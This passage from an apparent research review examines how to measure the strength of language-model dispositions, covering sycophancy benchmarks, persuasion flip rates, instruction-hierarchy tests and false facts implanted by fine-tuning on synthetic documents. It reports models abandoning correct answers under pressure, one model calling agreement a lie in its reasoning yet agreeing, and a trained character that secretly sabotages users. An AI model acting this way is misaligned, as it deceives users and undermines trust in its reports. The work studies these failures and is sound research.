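Averaging over random orders, as Bigelow and colleagues did, gives a stable number, but that number may not match the accuracy on any single prompt. Qwen3-8B labeled 42% of the dog descriptions correctly when seven of its eight examples said "cat", and 0% when all eight did. If position matters as much in that model as it did for the corrective example, the 42% could combine prompts that nearly always succeed with prompts that nearly always fail, depending on where the single "dog" example fell. A dose needs either a fixed order or a measure of how much the result varies across orders. The vision study reports variation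 between different sets of demonstrations. For Qwen3-VL 32B on counting legs, accuracy with sixteen demonstrations averaged 53.7%, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points, some of it due to random variation in the model's answers.

The cat and dog results also show that a low threshold may be a poor measure of what a model has learned. The meaning of "dog" is among the most thoroughly trained things in any language model, and several models labeled 90% to 100% of the descriptions correctly with no examples. Eight uniformly wrong examples cut accuracy to 12% or less in all six models tested, which had between 0.8 and 8 billion weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, the middle layers still encoded the right answer almost every time, but the upper layers overrode it.

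A further variation suggests that the examples work by setting which answers are permitted. When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of the probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The paper presents this as evidence against Bayesian accounts, since a model should learn nothing about animals from mixed nonsense labels. A defender of those accounts could reply that the labels are highly informative about which words count as answers. Either way, the threshold partly measures how readily a model copies the vocabulary of its prompt.

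The gap between uniform and balanced labels also depends on the prompt format. It was only 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct in its normal chat format. Without that format, it was 52 to 87 points in the two instruction-tuned models the researchers tested. A threshold measured on raw text may therefore differ greatly from the one users of the same model would encounter.

Finally, a long prompt may contain little that bears on the behavior. The vision study tested this by holding the number of demonstrations at sixteen and changing their content. Qwen3-VL 32B got 32.1% of the leg questions right with no demonstrations and 54.4% with standard ones. Demonstrations that counted flat shapes instead of legs gave 43.5%, ones about the color of animals 34.6%, and ones about traffic signs 25.2%. When blank images replaced the pictures, accuracy was 28.4%. Sixteen demonstrations thus helped a lot,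 a little or not at all, depending on how close they were to the question.

Similar differences appear with text about the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite undue agreement, for instance by making a claim that needs correcting. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Long, impersonal analytical text lowered the rate slightly, so length alone did not cause the increase. A language model graded the responses and matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 examples.

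To turn such text into a dose, an experimenter would have to hold its total length and position constant and vary only the share that is relevant. Deciding what is relevant is hard, because in the same tests, earlier conversation that revealed a user's personality also raised inappropriate agreement, even when that user was not the one now asking.

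## Counting turns and length of persuasion

Principles and worked examples can change a model's behavior without contradicting anything it has said. Arguing against an answer the model has just given is closer to what happens when a user disagrees with a chatbot. In persuasion experiments, researchers can measure the amount of persuasion by how many times someone argues with the model and how long each argument is.

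### Asking, arguing and asking again

In most of these experiments, a model answers a question, a simulated user or a block of text argues for a different answer, and the researcher asks the question again. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model gives up its first answer. Researchers usually count only cases where that answer was right, so if a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and abandons 20 of those answers, its flip rate is 25%. When the arguing continues over several turns, the turn of flip is the first turn at which the model gives up its answer. Slocum and colleagues used such debates to target facts they had implanted by fine-tuning, but most studies use facts and attitudes that models acquired in ordinary training.

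*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) proposed turn of flip as a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user at the expense of the truth. Its benchmark, SYCON-Bench, tests 17 models in five-turn conversations. In the debate setting, the researchers assign the model one side of a question, and the user then sends the same message four times, disagreeing without giving a reason. Two other settings use questions with a hidden stereotype or a false assumption, and the user follows a fixed sequence of tactics, such as citing personal experience and then a study.

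One published average for turn of flip is 0.72, which would be impossible if the first turn counted as 1, so the score apparently counts the turns for which a model holds its position, up to a maximum of 5. GPT-4o averaged 4.67 on the 100 debates. That score alone could mean that it failed to hold its position at the first turn in about 7 debates, or at the fifth turn in 33. A companion measure, the number of flips, counts changes of side between turns. GPT-4o averaged 0.08, or about eight changes in 100 debates, which rules out 33 late failures. But the researchers assigned the position, so even a perfect score on the debates shows mainly that a model follows its instructions.

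SYCON-Bench also compares models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. After the user disagreed once, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B kept its side in 94% of the debates it had started on that side, and the instruction-tuned version in 45%. For the larger Llama, the figures were 100% and 99%. Hong and colleagues conclude that this training makes models more sycophantic. But base models tended to repeat the same output from the second turn on, so they may have kept their side because they weren't responding to the user.

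Tang and colleagues ran into the same problem with three versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B. On the stereotype questions, the base version gave in on 8 of 100 items within 25 turns, the instruction-tuned version on 44, and the version trained to reason before answering on 62. The base version often settled into one fixed reply, and the judge counts a repeated correct reply as holding firm. Ranking the three by turn count would therefore suggest that training had made the model less firm, although the base version had hardly responded to the arguments.

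### Conversations that never flip

Many conversations end before the model gives in, and how a researcher treats them can matter more than the number of turns. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) reports data detailed enough to show this. The researchers gave six models yes/no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a social media post was hateful. They kept 1,236 questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, and had GPT-4o write false arguments against the right answers.

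Each conversation has up to four turns of persuasion. The first message just asserts the wrong answer. In some conversations the later messages repeat it, and in others they add logical arguments, claims of authority or emotional appeals. After each turn, the researchers ask the model the question, record the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and leave this check out of the conversation. They don't rely on the model's reply to the persuasion because a model can politely reject an argument and still change its answer.

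The table shows the share of conversations in which each model still held its answer, calculated from the published counts. All 19,075 conversations began with a correct answer.

| Model | Conversations | After turn 1 | After turn 2 | After turn 3 | After turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,488 | 93% | 77% | 69% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 3,088 | 68% | 48% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2,596 | 54% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
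| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3,539 | 59% | 36% | 32% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3,660 | 45% | 19% | 18% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,704 | 25% | 11% | 9% | 9% |

GPT-4o-mini never flipped in 2,282 of its 3,488 conversations, and Llama 3.3 70B never flipped in 621 of 3,660. In the conversations where they did flip, the average turn of the flip was 2.2 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.4 for Llama. These averages hide most of the difference between the models because they leave out the two-thirds of GPT-4o-mini's conversations in which it never flipped.

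Giving the unflipped conversations a number doesn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues record them as turn 6, so their averages can exceed 5 even though the persuasion stops after turn 4. With 6, the averages for the two models are 4.7 and 2.2. With 10, they would be 7.3 and 2.8, and the gap between the models would grow from about 2.5 turns to 4.5 without any change in their behavior.

Medical statisticians have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They call these cases censored, meaning that the survival time is longer than the trial by an unknown amount. They therefore report the share surviving at each point, as the table does, and the median survival time if half the patients have died. For conversations, the median is the turn by which half have flipped, so it is a reversal threshold measured in turns. The median is 1 for Llama 3.3 70B and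 Llama 3.2 3B, and 2 for Mistral and the two Qwen models. GPT-4o-mini has no median in these data because most of its conversations had not flipped by turn 4, so its threshold, if it has one, is later than that.

In the table, the models differ mainly in the first two turns. The chance of flipping at the first turn ranged from 7% for GPT-4o-mini to 75% for Llama 3.2 3B. Among conversations that had survived two turns without flipping, every model's chance of flipping was between 9% and 12% at the third turn and between 3% and 9% at the fourth, so the surviving answers of a weak model were about as stable as those of a strong one.

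There are at least two explanations for this. Later messages may have less effect, much as later demonstrations count for less in the theory of Bigelow and colleagues. Alternatively, some of a model's answers may not change however many messages of this kind it receives, and the first two turns may change all the others. In that case, the shares in the table describe a mixture of answers with a low threshold and answers with no threshold, and a single threshold for the model would describe neither group.

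In longer conversations, the chance of flipping seems to fall but not reach zero. When Tang and colleagues questioned GPT-5.6 Terra on false facts, it still held its position on 75 of 100 items after five turns. Over the next four blocks of five turns, it gave in on 27%, 15%, 11% and 17% of the items it still held at the start of each block. The last three figures reflect only five to eight flips each, so the rise at the end may be noise.

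One turn isn't a constant amount of pressure either. GPT-4o-mini was more than twice as likely to flip at the second turn as at the first, probably because the first message contained no argument. The turn of flip depends on the persuader as well as the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 20% of the false facts within five turns when Tang and colleagues used the fixed scripts from SYCON-Bench, and on 50% when another model chose each challenge based on the last reply. When a weaker model did the persuading, the rate after 25 turns fell from 92% to 75%.

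The wording of the check can also change the result. Huang and colleagues' counts come from runs where the models also stated their confidence from 0 to 5. Asking for this number reduced the share of hateful-post questions on which Qwen 2.5 7B held firm for four turns from 61% to 5%, but raised Mistral 7B's share on general facts from 9% to 45%. Without the confidence request, Qwen 2.5 7B was firmer than the 72B version, holding on 49% of questions against 33%. In the counts above, which include the request, the two are nearly level.

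Stated confidence also gives a rough test of whether answers hold out because they started strong. If so, answers that never flipped should have started with higher confidence than answers that flipped at the first turn. They did in four of the models, including GPT-4o-mini (4.56 against 4.20), but not in Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen's unflipped answers started at only 2.85, compared with 4.01 for those that flipped at the first turn. In these two models, either the starting odds don't determine which answers hold out, or stated confidence is a poor measure of those odds.

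### One sentence or ten

Argument length seems easier to control than the number of turns because a researcher can specify it exactly. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of length, covering seven models and 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In one session, the researchers told a model to write an argument of 1, 3, 5 or 10 sentences for a wrong option. In a fresh session, they asked the question normally and, if the answer was right, showed the argument with a note that it supported another choice, then asked again. No user expressed disagreement, so any change of answer should come from the argument rather than social pressure.

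The table gives the share of correct answers that each model abandoned. The last column shows what changed when the prompt also included the claim that the model had written the argument itself in an earlier session.

| Model | One sentence | Ten sentences | Average of four lengths | Change when told the argument was its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 96.8% | 97.3% | +0.5 points |
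| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.6% | 79.3% | 75.8% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 61.4% | 71.9% | 64.3% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 36.3% | 45.8% | 39.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.1% | 21.3% | 23.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.4% | 20.7% | 23.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 19.1% | 15.7% | 17.5% | +2.9 |
| Mean | 48.4% | 50.2% | 48.7% | +7.1 |

The mean flip rate stayed between 47% and 50% at all four lengths, while individual models differed by up to 80 percentage points. Only the two smaller Qwen models flipped significantly more often when the argument was longer. The three firmest models flipped slightly less often, but these drops are within the margin of error. Going from one sentence to ten changed the log-odds of flipping by at most about 0.5, for Qwen3.5 4B, compared with a gap of about 5.1 between the firmest and least firm models.

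Length is therefore a poor measure of dose in this experiment. If each sentence added evidence for the wrong answer, even with a steep discount for later ones, every curve should rise. A sentence evidently isn't a unit of evidence in the way a demonstration roughly is. A model asked for ten sentences may pad out its one good point, or a longer argument may give a capable reader more errors to find. When models held their answers, their replies were longer, about 1,800 characters against 1,150, and contained more phrases of disagreement as the arguments grew. This fits the idea that models find more to reject in a longer argument but doesn't establish it.

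The experiment also lacks a control with no argument. Every challenge contained at least one sentence of argument, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed if the researchers had simply asked again. That number may be large, since *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the bare question "are you sure?" flipped 46% of classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. This is close to 48.7%, but the models and tasks were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The same paper criticizes sycophancy benchmarks for fixing the number of turns and the wording of the challenge instead of varying them.

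Repeating a claim can also have most of the effect of arguing for it. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, argued with nine models over three turns. In seven open models, restating the false answer flipped 76% of correct answers, and none of the six more elaborate techniques did better. For these models, the text after the first assertion had little or no effect. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, restating the answer flipped 32%, and an argument that cited evidence flipped 41%.

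### What does move the flip rate

The sentence about authorship changed the flip rate more than the argument's length did. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that it raised the rate in all seven models they tested, and that for Qwen3.5 4B it had almost twice the effect of nine more sentences of argument. They suggest that a model defers to what it believes is its own earlier reasoning. The argument was the same in both conditions, so measuring the dose by the argument alone would miss this effect.

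How often a model flips also depends on which model wrote the argument. For the ten-sentence arguments, the researchers showed every model the arguments written by the other six. The challenged model explained 77% of the variation in flip rates, the writer 12% and the subject 9%. The firmest models (GPT-5.1, Qwen3.5 35B and Gemma 4 26B) also wrote the most persuasive wrong arguments, and Llama 3.1 8B, which gave way almost every time, wrote the least persuasive ones.

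The 77% suggests that a model's tendency to give way is fairly stable across persuaders, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to measure firmness. It doesn't show where the tendency comes from. Model size is one possible source, but the evidence is mixed. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the larger models were firmer. But Llama 3.3 70B flipped almost twice as often as Qwen3.5 9B, and among the older Qwen 2.5 models that Huang and colleagues tested without a confidence request, the small one was firmer.

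Nikeghbal and colleagues then picked, for each question, the argument that had flipped the most models. These arguments raised the average flip rate from 50.2% to 61.5%, with a 23.6-point increase for Qwen3.5 9B. Part of this gain comes from selecting and testing the arguments on the same seven models, so new models would probably show a smaller increase. Still, both sets of arguments were ten sentences long, and the choice of argument changed the flip rate far more than adding sentences did.

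The flip rate varied almost as widely between subjects as between models. Averaged over all models, lengths and both kinds of attribution, it was 21% for elementary mathematics and 81% for moral disputes. Nine of the ten subjects with the lowest flip rates were in science, technology or mathematics. A model can recheck a sum, while a plausible argument about a moral dispute is easier to construct and harder to refute. Because wrong arguments can be stronger in moral disputes, the gap doesn't show that training instilled mathematics more deeply than ethics.

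A model's reluctance to argue for a falsehood is also a poor predictor of how well it will resist one. Llama 3.1 8B refused to write 41% of the arguments for wrong answers, the highest rate of the seven models, but flipped on 97% or more of its right answers. GPT-5.1 refused 0.1% and flipped on about 27%, counting both the anonymous and the self-attributed arguments.

### Accepting a correction and giving in

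A flip rate for false arguments counts every change of mind as a failure, but users are often right, and a model that never changed its answers would also keep its mistakes. *FIGS* (2026), another sycophancy benchmark, makes this objection to SYCON-Bench, where the user never gives a valid reason to change. The score therefore can't distinguish a model that resists only empty pressure from one that would also resist good evidence.

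Tan and colleagues tested separately whether a model resists false arguments and whether it accepts true ones. They argued for a false answer when the model's first answer was right, and for the true answer when it was wrong. They used knowledge questions from professional subjects and safety questions with one safe answer. They also used direct preference optimization to further train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one only to resist false arguments and the other to resist false arguments and accept true ones.

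The table shows the share of answers that changed after three turns.

| Model | Knowledge: gave in to false argument | Knowledge: accepted true correction | Safety: gave in to false argument | Safety: accepted true correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 85% | 12% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Llama, trained to resist | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama, trained on both | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

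The version trained only to resist gave in to false arguments least often, so it is the best of the four by the usual measure. But it also rejected 99% of true corrections on the safety questions, because its training taught it to ignore arguments regardless of their merits. The version trained on both true and false arguments was much better at telling them apart on the safety questions. It improved only modestly on the knowledge questions, where it still gave up 74% of its right answers.

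GPT-4o kept 49% of its correct answers to knowledge questions when it was argued with. Tan and colleagues' headline figure is 27% because it is a share of all the questions, including the 44% that GPT-4o got wrong before anyone argued with it.

The gap between the two rates is also an imperfect measure of judgment. The true corrections all concern questions the model got wrong, and it was probably less confident in those answers. It might therefore accept more corrections than falsehoods even if it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. A fairer test would compare true and false arguments on questions where the model's initial confidence was similar.

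Huang and colleagues also trained models to resist persuasion, with 400 examples per model. Afterwards, GPT-4o-mini kept its correct answers 99% of the time when pressured, up from 60%, while Llama 3.3 70B went from 13% to 14%. Part of the gap may come from the training method, since OpenAI's own service trained GPT-4o-mini and the researchers trained the open models with a lighter technique. Even so, resistance ranged from 12% to 99% across models trained on the same number of examples, which makes it hard to infer how much training a model received from how well it resists. The researchers checked that the models still answered correctly without pressure, but not that they would accept a true correction.

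A model can also give in while its reasoning still favors the right answer. For models that write a reasoning trace before replying, Tang and colleagues examined the trace at the turn where the model gave in. On the false facts, the trace still contained the right answer in 83% of these cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. In one conversation about how stoplights detect cars, DeepSeek described agreeing with the user as a lie in its trace and planned a correction, but left it out of its reply. A trace may mention the right answer only because it appeared earlier in the conversation, so these percentages may overstate how often a model's reasoning still favors that answer when it gives in.

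If models do often give in knowingly, the turn of flip depends on at least two trained dispositions, one to state what is true and one to agree with the user. Training a model to be more agreeable without changing its knowledge would make it flip earlier, but the lower count would not be evidence that the model holds the fact less firmly.

### More turns or more attempts

A persuader who fails can keep arguing or start a new conversation, and counting turns measures something different from counting conversations. In a single conversation, each new argument adds to the earlier ones, and the model's refusals also stay in the context. In the theory of Wolf and colleagues, each refusal is evidence for the well-behaved side of the model and makes the next argument less effective. Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, removes the influence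 of earlier refusals by giving the model a fresh conversation for every attempt.

Repeated attempts can make a firmly held behavior look weak. Suppose a model gives in to a single argument 10% of the time. Over eight independent conversations with one argument each, the chance that it gives in at least once is 57%. That chance passes 50% at the seventh conversation, or at the 69th for a model that gives in 1% of the time. It always passes 50% eventually if the flip rate is above zero, and the number of conversations this takes adds no information beyond that rate. Within one conversation, the chance of a reversal may never reach 50%, however many turns are added, because it depends on how the model responds as the arguments accumulate.

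## Instructions and challenges of increasing strength

Turns, conversations and demonstrations can be counted, but instructions, like the levels of challenge in *Jagged Judges*, can at best be ranked by strength. A researcher who labels "please answer differently", "you must answer differently" and "ignore what you were taught" as 1, 2 and 3 could just as well label them 1, 10 and 100. The order would stay the same, but a dose-response curve fitted to the new labels would have a different midpoint and slope.

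An instruction, like activation steering, presumably adds some amount to the log-odds, but we can't tell how much from its wording. If one model drops the trained behavior at "please" and another only at "you must", the second has the higher threshold, provided the wordings have the same order of strength for both models, but it could be slightly higher or ten times higher.

For some purposes, knowing the order of the levels is enough. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) numbers claims of authority from 1 to 3, with 0 for no pressure, and calls a model pressure-independent if its answers have the same probabilities at every level as at level 0. A model must also respond to evidence, so it can't pass by ignoring its context. This definition doesn't require distances between levels, but it gives only a pass or a fail.

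### Stronger wording, weaker effect

Even ranking challenges by strength can be hard. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, applied five forms of pressure to five models that answer questions about images. For each model, they kept the questions it got right without pressure, then added a user message favoring a wrong answer. The message stated the answer flatly, offered it as the user's belief, expressed conviction about it, claimed authority for it, or appealed to social consensus. The table gives the share of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

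| Model | Statement | Belief | Conviction | Authority | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79% | 30% | 18% | 51% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 36% | 14% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31% | 12% | 10% | 18% | 15% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 67% | 44% | 53% | 65% | 69% |
| Grok 4.2 | 53% | 29% | 25% | 39% | 39% |

The flat statement was the most effective form in four of the five models, and conviction was the least effective in the same four. On average, the statement changed 58% of answers and conviction 24%. Conviction may be weaker because a phrase about the user's confidence marks the claim as an opinion. Ranking the forms by how forceful they sound would therefore produce a curve that falls where it should rise. Ranking them by effect doesn't help either, because the order for Mistral Small 4 differs from the others.

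How the types of pressure rank in strength also depends on whether the model has already answered. When the pressure came in a second message, after the model's reply, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in to conviction 42% of the time, compared with 14% when it came in a single message. Grok 4.2 gave in to authority 1% of the time, compared with 39%. Across the models, authority was stronger than consensus in a single message but weaker in a second one.

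Some of the differences between forms come from the exact wording. When Islam and colleagues wrote three more paraphrases of each form, the spread in log-odds between forms was only 2.1 times the spread between paraphrases of the same form. Statement and authority were still distinguishable from the rest, but the test couldn't reliably separate conviction from belief or from consensus.

Other studies find similar effects from small changes in wording. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared logically related versions of instructions that require an exact count. One version that used "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with the positive version, while another that used "avoid" nearly matched the positive version. Across nine models, lengthening the positive version lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and moving its target later in the sentence lowered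 it by 18.2. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested nine models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. It found that the known failure to acknowledge a user's mistaken belief shrinks or disappears with some phrasings.

Tone is also hard to turn into a scale. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, from very polite to very rude. GPT-4o answered 80.8% of the very polite versions correctly and 84.8% of the very rude ones, a gap of two questions in fifty. Earlier studies had linked rudeness to worse answers, so even the direction of the effect may depend on the model.

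### Ways to build a scale

One way to order instructions by strength is to make each level contain everything in the level below it. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) does this in tests where a system prompt sets a rule and the user tries to get the model to break it. The first level states the rule. The second adds clauses against evasion, such as an instruction to ignore override attempts. The third also prescribes the wording of a refusal. Across 32 model configurations, compliance rose from 78.3% at the first level to 93.2% at the second, then fell to 85.0% at the third.

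The third level uses a different test, so the fall doesn't mean that the longest instruction was weaker. A model passes at that level only if it keeps the rule and also gives the prescribed refusal, which is harder. The third level also leaves out indirect requests, in which the user tries to elicit the forbidden behavior without asking for it. Comparing instructions across levels requires the same standard for passing and the same opposing requests at every level.

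An instruction's position in the context is another possible scale of its strength. Developers train many models to rank instructions in the system prompt above those from the user, and both above instructions in text returned by a tool, such as a web page. If training worked perfectly, moving an instruction up this hierarchy would increase its strength without changing its wording. But Slocum and colleagues found nearly the reverse order for evidence. They gave models a full description of the facts that contradicted an implanted belief, and it had the least effect in the system prompt and the most as a web search result. The order of positions therefore differs for commands and evidence, perhaps because a model can obey its system prompt and still treat a search result as the better source on what is true.

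Repeating an instruction would make strength countable again, since a prompt can state it once, five times or twenty times. But a repeated sentence adds no content. In the conversations of Huang and colleagues, the third and fourth messages changed far fewer answers than the first two, and the tenth copy of an instruction might have almost no effect.

A researcher could also measure distances directly by putting two contrary instructions in one prompt and recording which one the model follows. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did something similar with personality traits in *Open Character Training*. They told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and a second model judged which it had chosen. From 25,000 such choices, they calculated Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, for about 150 traits. Elo scores for instructions would give distances in log-odds, because a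 gap in scores corresponds to the odds of winning, with 400 points meaning odds of ten to one. The table above suggests that each model would need its own scale.

### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues mostly avoid the problem of scale by keeping the challenge the same and varying how the disposition got into the model. They implanted 24 false facts, usually in Llama 3.3 70B and one at a time. The facts fall into four levels of plausibility:

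- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025
- earlier events that didn't happen but could have, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- blatant falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance

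For each fact, the researchers wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. They then tried three ways of implanting the fact. For the prompted version, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts, and the researchers kept the most convincing one. For direct editing, they broke the description into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit to change the associations in the model's weights. For the trained version, they generated 40,000 documents (about 20 million tokens) that treat the fact as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and fine-tuned the model on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

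Direct editing mostly failed even before the models were challenged. It often implanted one consequence of a fact without the rest, and making more edits didn't help. Comparing the prompted and trained models is more useful because both applied the false facts to related tasks.

### Telling a model to doubt itself

In one challenge, a system prompt told the model it had just been fine-tuned on something false and asked it to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". This lowered the trained models' belief in the implanted facts slightly and the prompted models' belief substantially. A second challenge showed the model a text that asserted the fact and asked what was wrong with it. The trained models usually failed to find the error, except for the least plausible facts. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact for four turns. The trained models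 mostly kept to it, while the prompted ones often gave it up.

One of the false facts was that Kansas voters narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022; they rejected it. When told to doubt their training, the prompted model answered that voters had defeated the amendment, while the trained model repeated the false result, including the invented margin of 52% to 48%. When asked to find the error in a text asserting the false result, the trained model disputed a detail about whether courts were still blocking an abortion ban and then confirmed that the amendment had passed.

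Prior odds may explain why a prompted belief collapses. A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the true fact keeps its original prior and only the evidence in the prompt supports the false one. An instruction to the model to distrust what it was told can cancel that evidence. Training changes the weights instead, so the context contains no text to discount.

But an instruction to say what it "actually believes" may not push the model away from a trained belief at all. If training has made the false fact the model's own answer, the model follows the instruction by stating the false fact. The same instruction then puts strong pressure on a prompted model but almost none on a trained one. This makes it a good test of whether training has replaced the default answer, but a poor measure of how hard the new answer would be to change.

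The debate may also have been mild. In the published Kansas debate with the trained model, Claude argues that such a narrow margin couldn't have changed the law so quickly, but doesn't state the real result. An opponent who cited the actual vote count might have done better.

Other tests in the study make the instruction stronger by adding information. One version is a request that the model scrutinize its knowledge, the next adds that some of its recent answers supported a false belief, and the last adds that its developers fine-tuned it to believe something false. As the information increased, trained models became slightly less likely to state the false fact, while prompted models became much less likely to. The request to scrutinize had slightly more effect in the user's message than in the system prompt. Surrounding the question with up to ten distracting clauses had no effect on the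 trained models.

Evidence had far more effect than any of these instructions. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, belief in the implanted facts fell sharply. When users presented the account, its effect grew with the confidence and authority they claimed. This is one of the few graded scales on which the effects followed the expected order, perhaps because the account was the same at every level.

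Slocum and colleagues also ran this test in reverse, giving the original model a search result that supported the false facts. For most kinds of fact, the original model moved toward the falsehood about as far as the trained model had moved toward the truth. On this measure, a fact implanted with 40,000 documents is about as easy to reverse as one the model learned in its main training. The researchers conclude that models are very sensitive to authoritative text of any kind. If so, a search result is too strong an intervention to separate firm beliefs from weak ones.

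Extra time to think made almost no difference. The researchers tested six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They either told it to think for a set time, from five seconds to a full working day, or forced it to use an exact number of reasoning tokens, up to 1,200. Neither method consistently reduced belief, and beyond 1,200 tokens the model mostly repeated itself. It switched between the false and true versions while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer, mostly toward the truth for blatant falsehoods and toward the falsehood for plausible ones.

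The trained models were less resistant when the belief was a blatant falsehood, but this depended on the challenge. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. Asking a model to critique its own answer also reduced belief in blatant falsehoods, and in some cases telling it that another model had written the answer helped it find the error. Nikeghbal and colleagues found a similar effect of authorship, with models giving in more often to arguments they took to be their own.

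A model might also hold firm because it is role-playing someone who believes the fact. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current tests can't separate belief from role-play. Slocum and colleagues tried to separate them by putting models in situations where the false answer would cause harm. A model told to pretend often stopped pretending, while the trained model kept giving the false answer when the belief was a subtle error or a false event from before its cutoff. The post considers harmful beliefs a slightly better test because a model might refuse to role-play them, but notes that models don't always refuse.

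### What probes found

Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to tell true statements from false ones. They trained it on 200 general-knowledge questions and then applied it to the implanted facts. For both the prompted and the trained models, the probe usually classified the false fact as true and the real one as false, except when the false fact was blatantly false. The two kinds of belief therefore look alike by this measure, although only the trained one holds up when challenged.

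In a harder test, they then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and left 20 other subjects untouched. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested whether the probes could recognize falsehood in the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. These two kinds were the most plausible.

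A probe that detects a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The generated documents contain far more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers found that a probe of this kind relied partly on features for how normal or unexpected a statement is. According to the forum post *What happens when you train models on false facts*, training on such documents makes true and false statements harder to separate in general, so a probe might also miss an implanted falsehood. Slocum and colleagues checked that their probes still worked well on subjects they had not altered, which makes this explanation for a miss less likely in their case.

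### Did more documents make beliefs harder to reverse?

An appendix to the study varies the amount of training, using 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents. Most false facts took hold between 2,000 and 10,000. The researchers didn't repeat the instruction, the critique or the debate at each amount, so the study doesn't show how resistance to them changes with training. But one of their tests does include contrary text. In it, they show the model full descriptions of the true world and the false one side by side and ask which is more likely.

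After training on 10,000 documents, the models already gave the false answer to most plain questions about the more plausible facts. On the comparison test, they kept moving toward the false version as the number of documents rose to 40,000, much as Dierking and colleagues' checkpoints kept changing under a contrary instruction. But the comparison test uses a single fixed dose of context, which includes arguments both for and against the falsehood. The extra documents may therefore have made the models more receptive to the arguments for it without making them more resistant to the arguments against it.

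The number of documents is also an incomplete measure of training. When the researchers kept the number of training steps the same but used only 2,000 distinct documents, the model learned the plausible facts as well as before, but its belief in one blatant falsehood dropped from 80% to 50%. When they restricted the fine-tuning to a very small change in the weights, the model needed ten passes through the documents, instead of one, to acquire a strong belief.

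Even with the same amount of training, facts differed widely in how strongly the model came to believe them. The probability that the original model assigned to each false answer in a two-choice question predicted much of this difference (r² near 0.6 on most tests), as the additive theory implies. A fact that resists reversal may therefore have been trained heavily, or it may have been easy to believe from the start.

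The framing of the training also mattered. The researchers fine-tuned a model on conversations that asserted the false facts, under a system prompt that called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without the prompt, the model no longer stated the false facts. Merely labeling the documents as false had little effect, except on blatant falsehoods. A developer who looked only at the number of training examples would expect all these models to hold the facts about equally firmly.

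### Characters told to drop the act

Maiya and colleagues applied the same kind of challenge to personality. They trained eleven characters, including a sarcastic one, a poetic one and one that secretly sabotages its users, into three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). They first used direct preference optimization to teach each model to prefer replies that a larger model had written in character over its own ordinary replies. They then trained the model on 12,000 texts it had written itself, either reflecting on its character or talking with a copy of itself.

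One study tested how firmly models held a character by adding an instruction to drop any role-play, in eight versions, to 500 ordinary prompts. A separate classifier then guessed which of the eleven characters had written each reply. It would usually guess wrong if the model had gone back to sounding like a standard assistant. Characters created by system prompt were the most fragile. Those created by activation steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and trained characters held up best on average.

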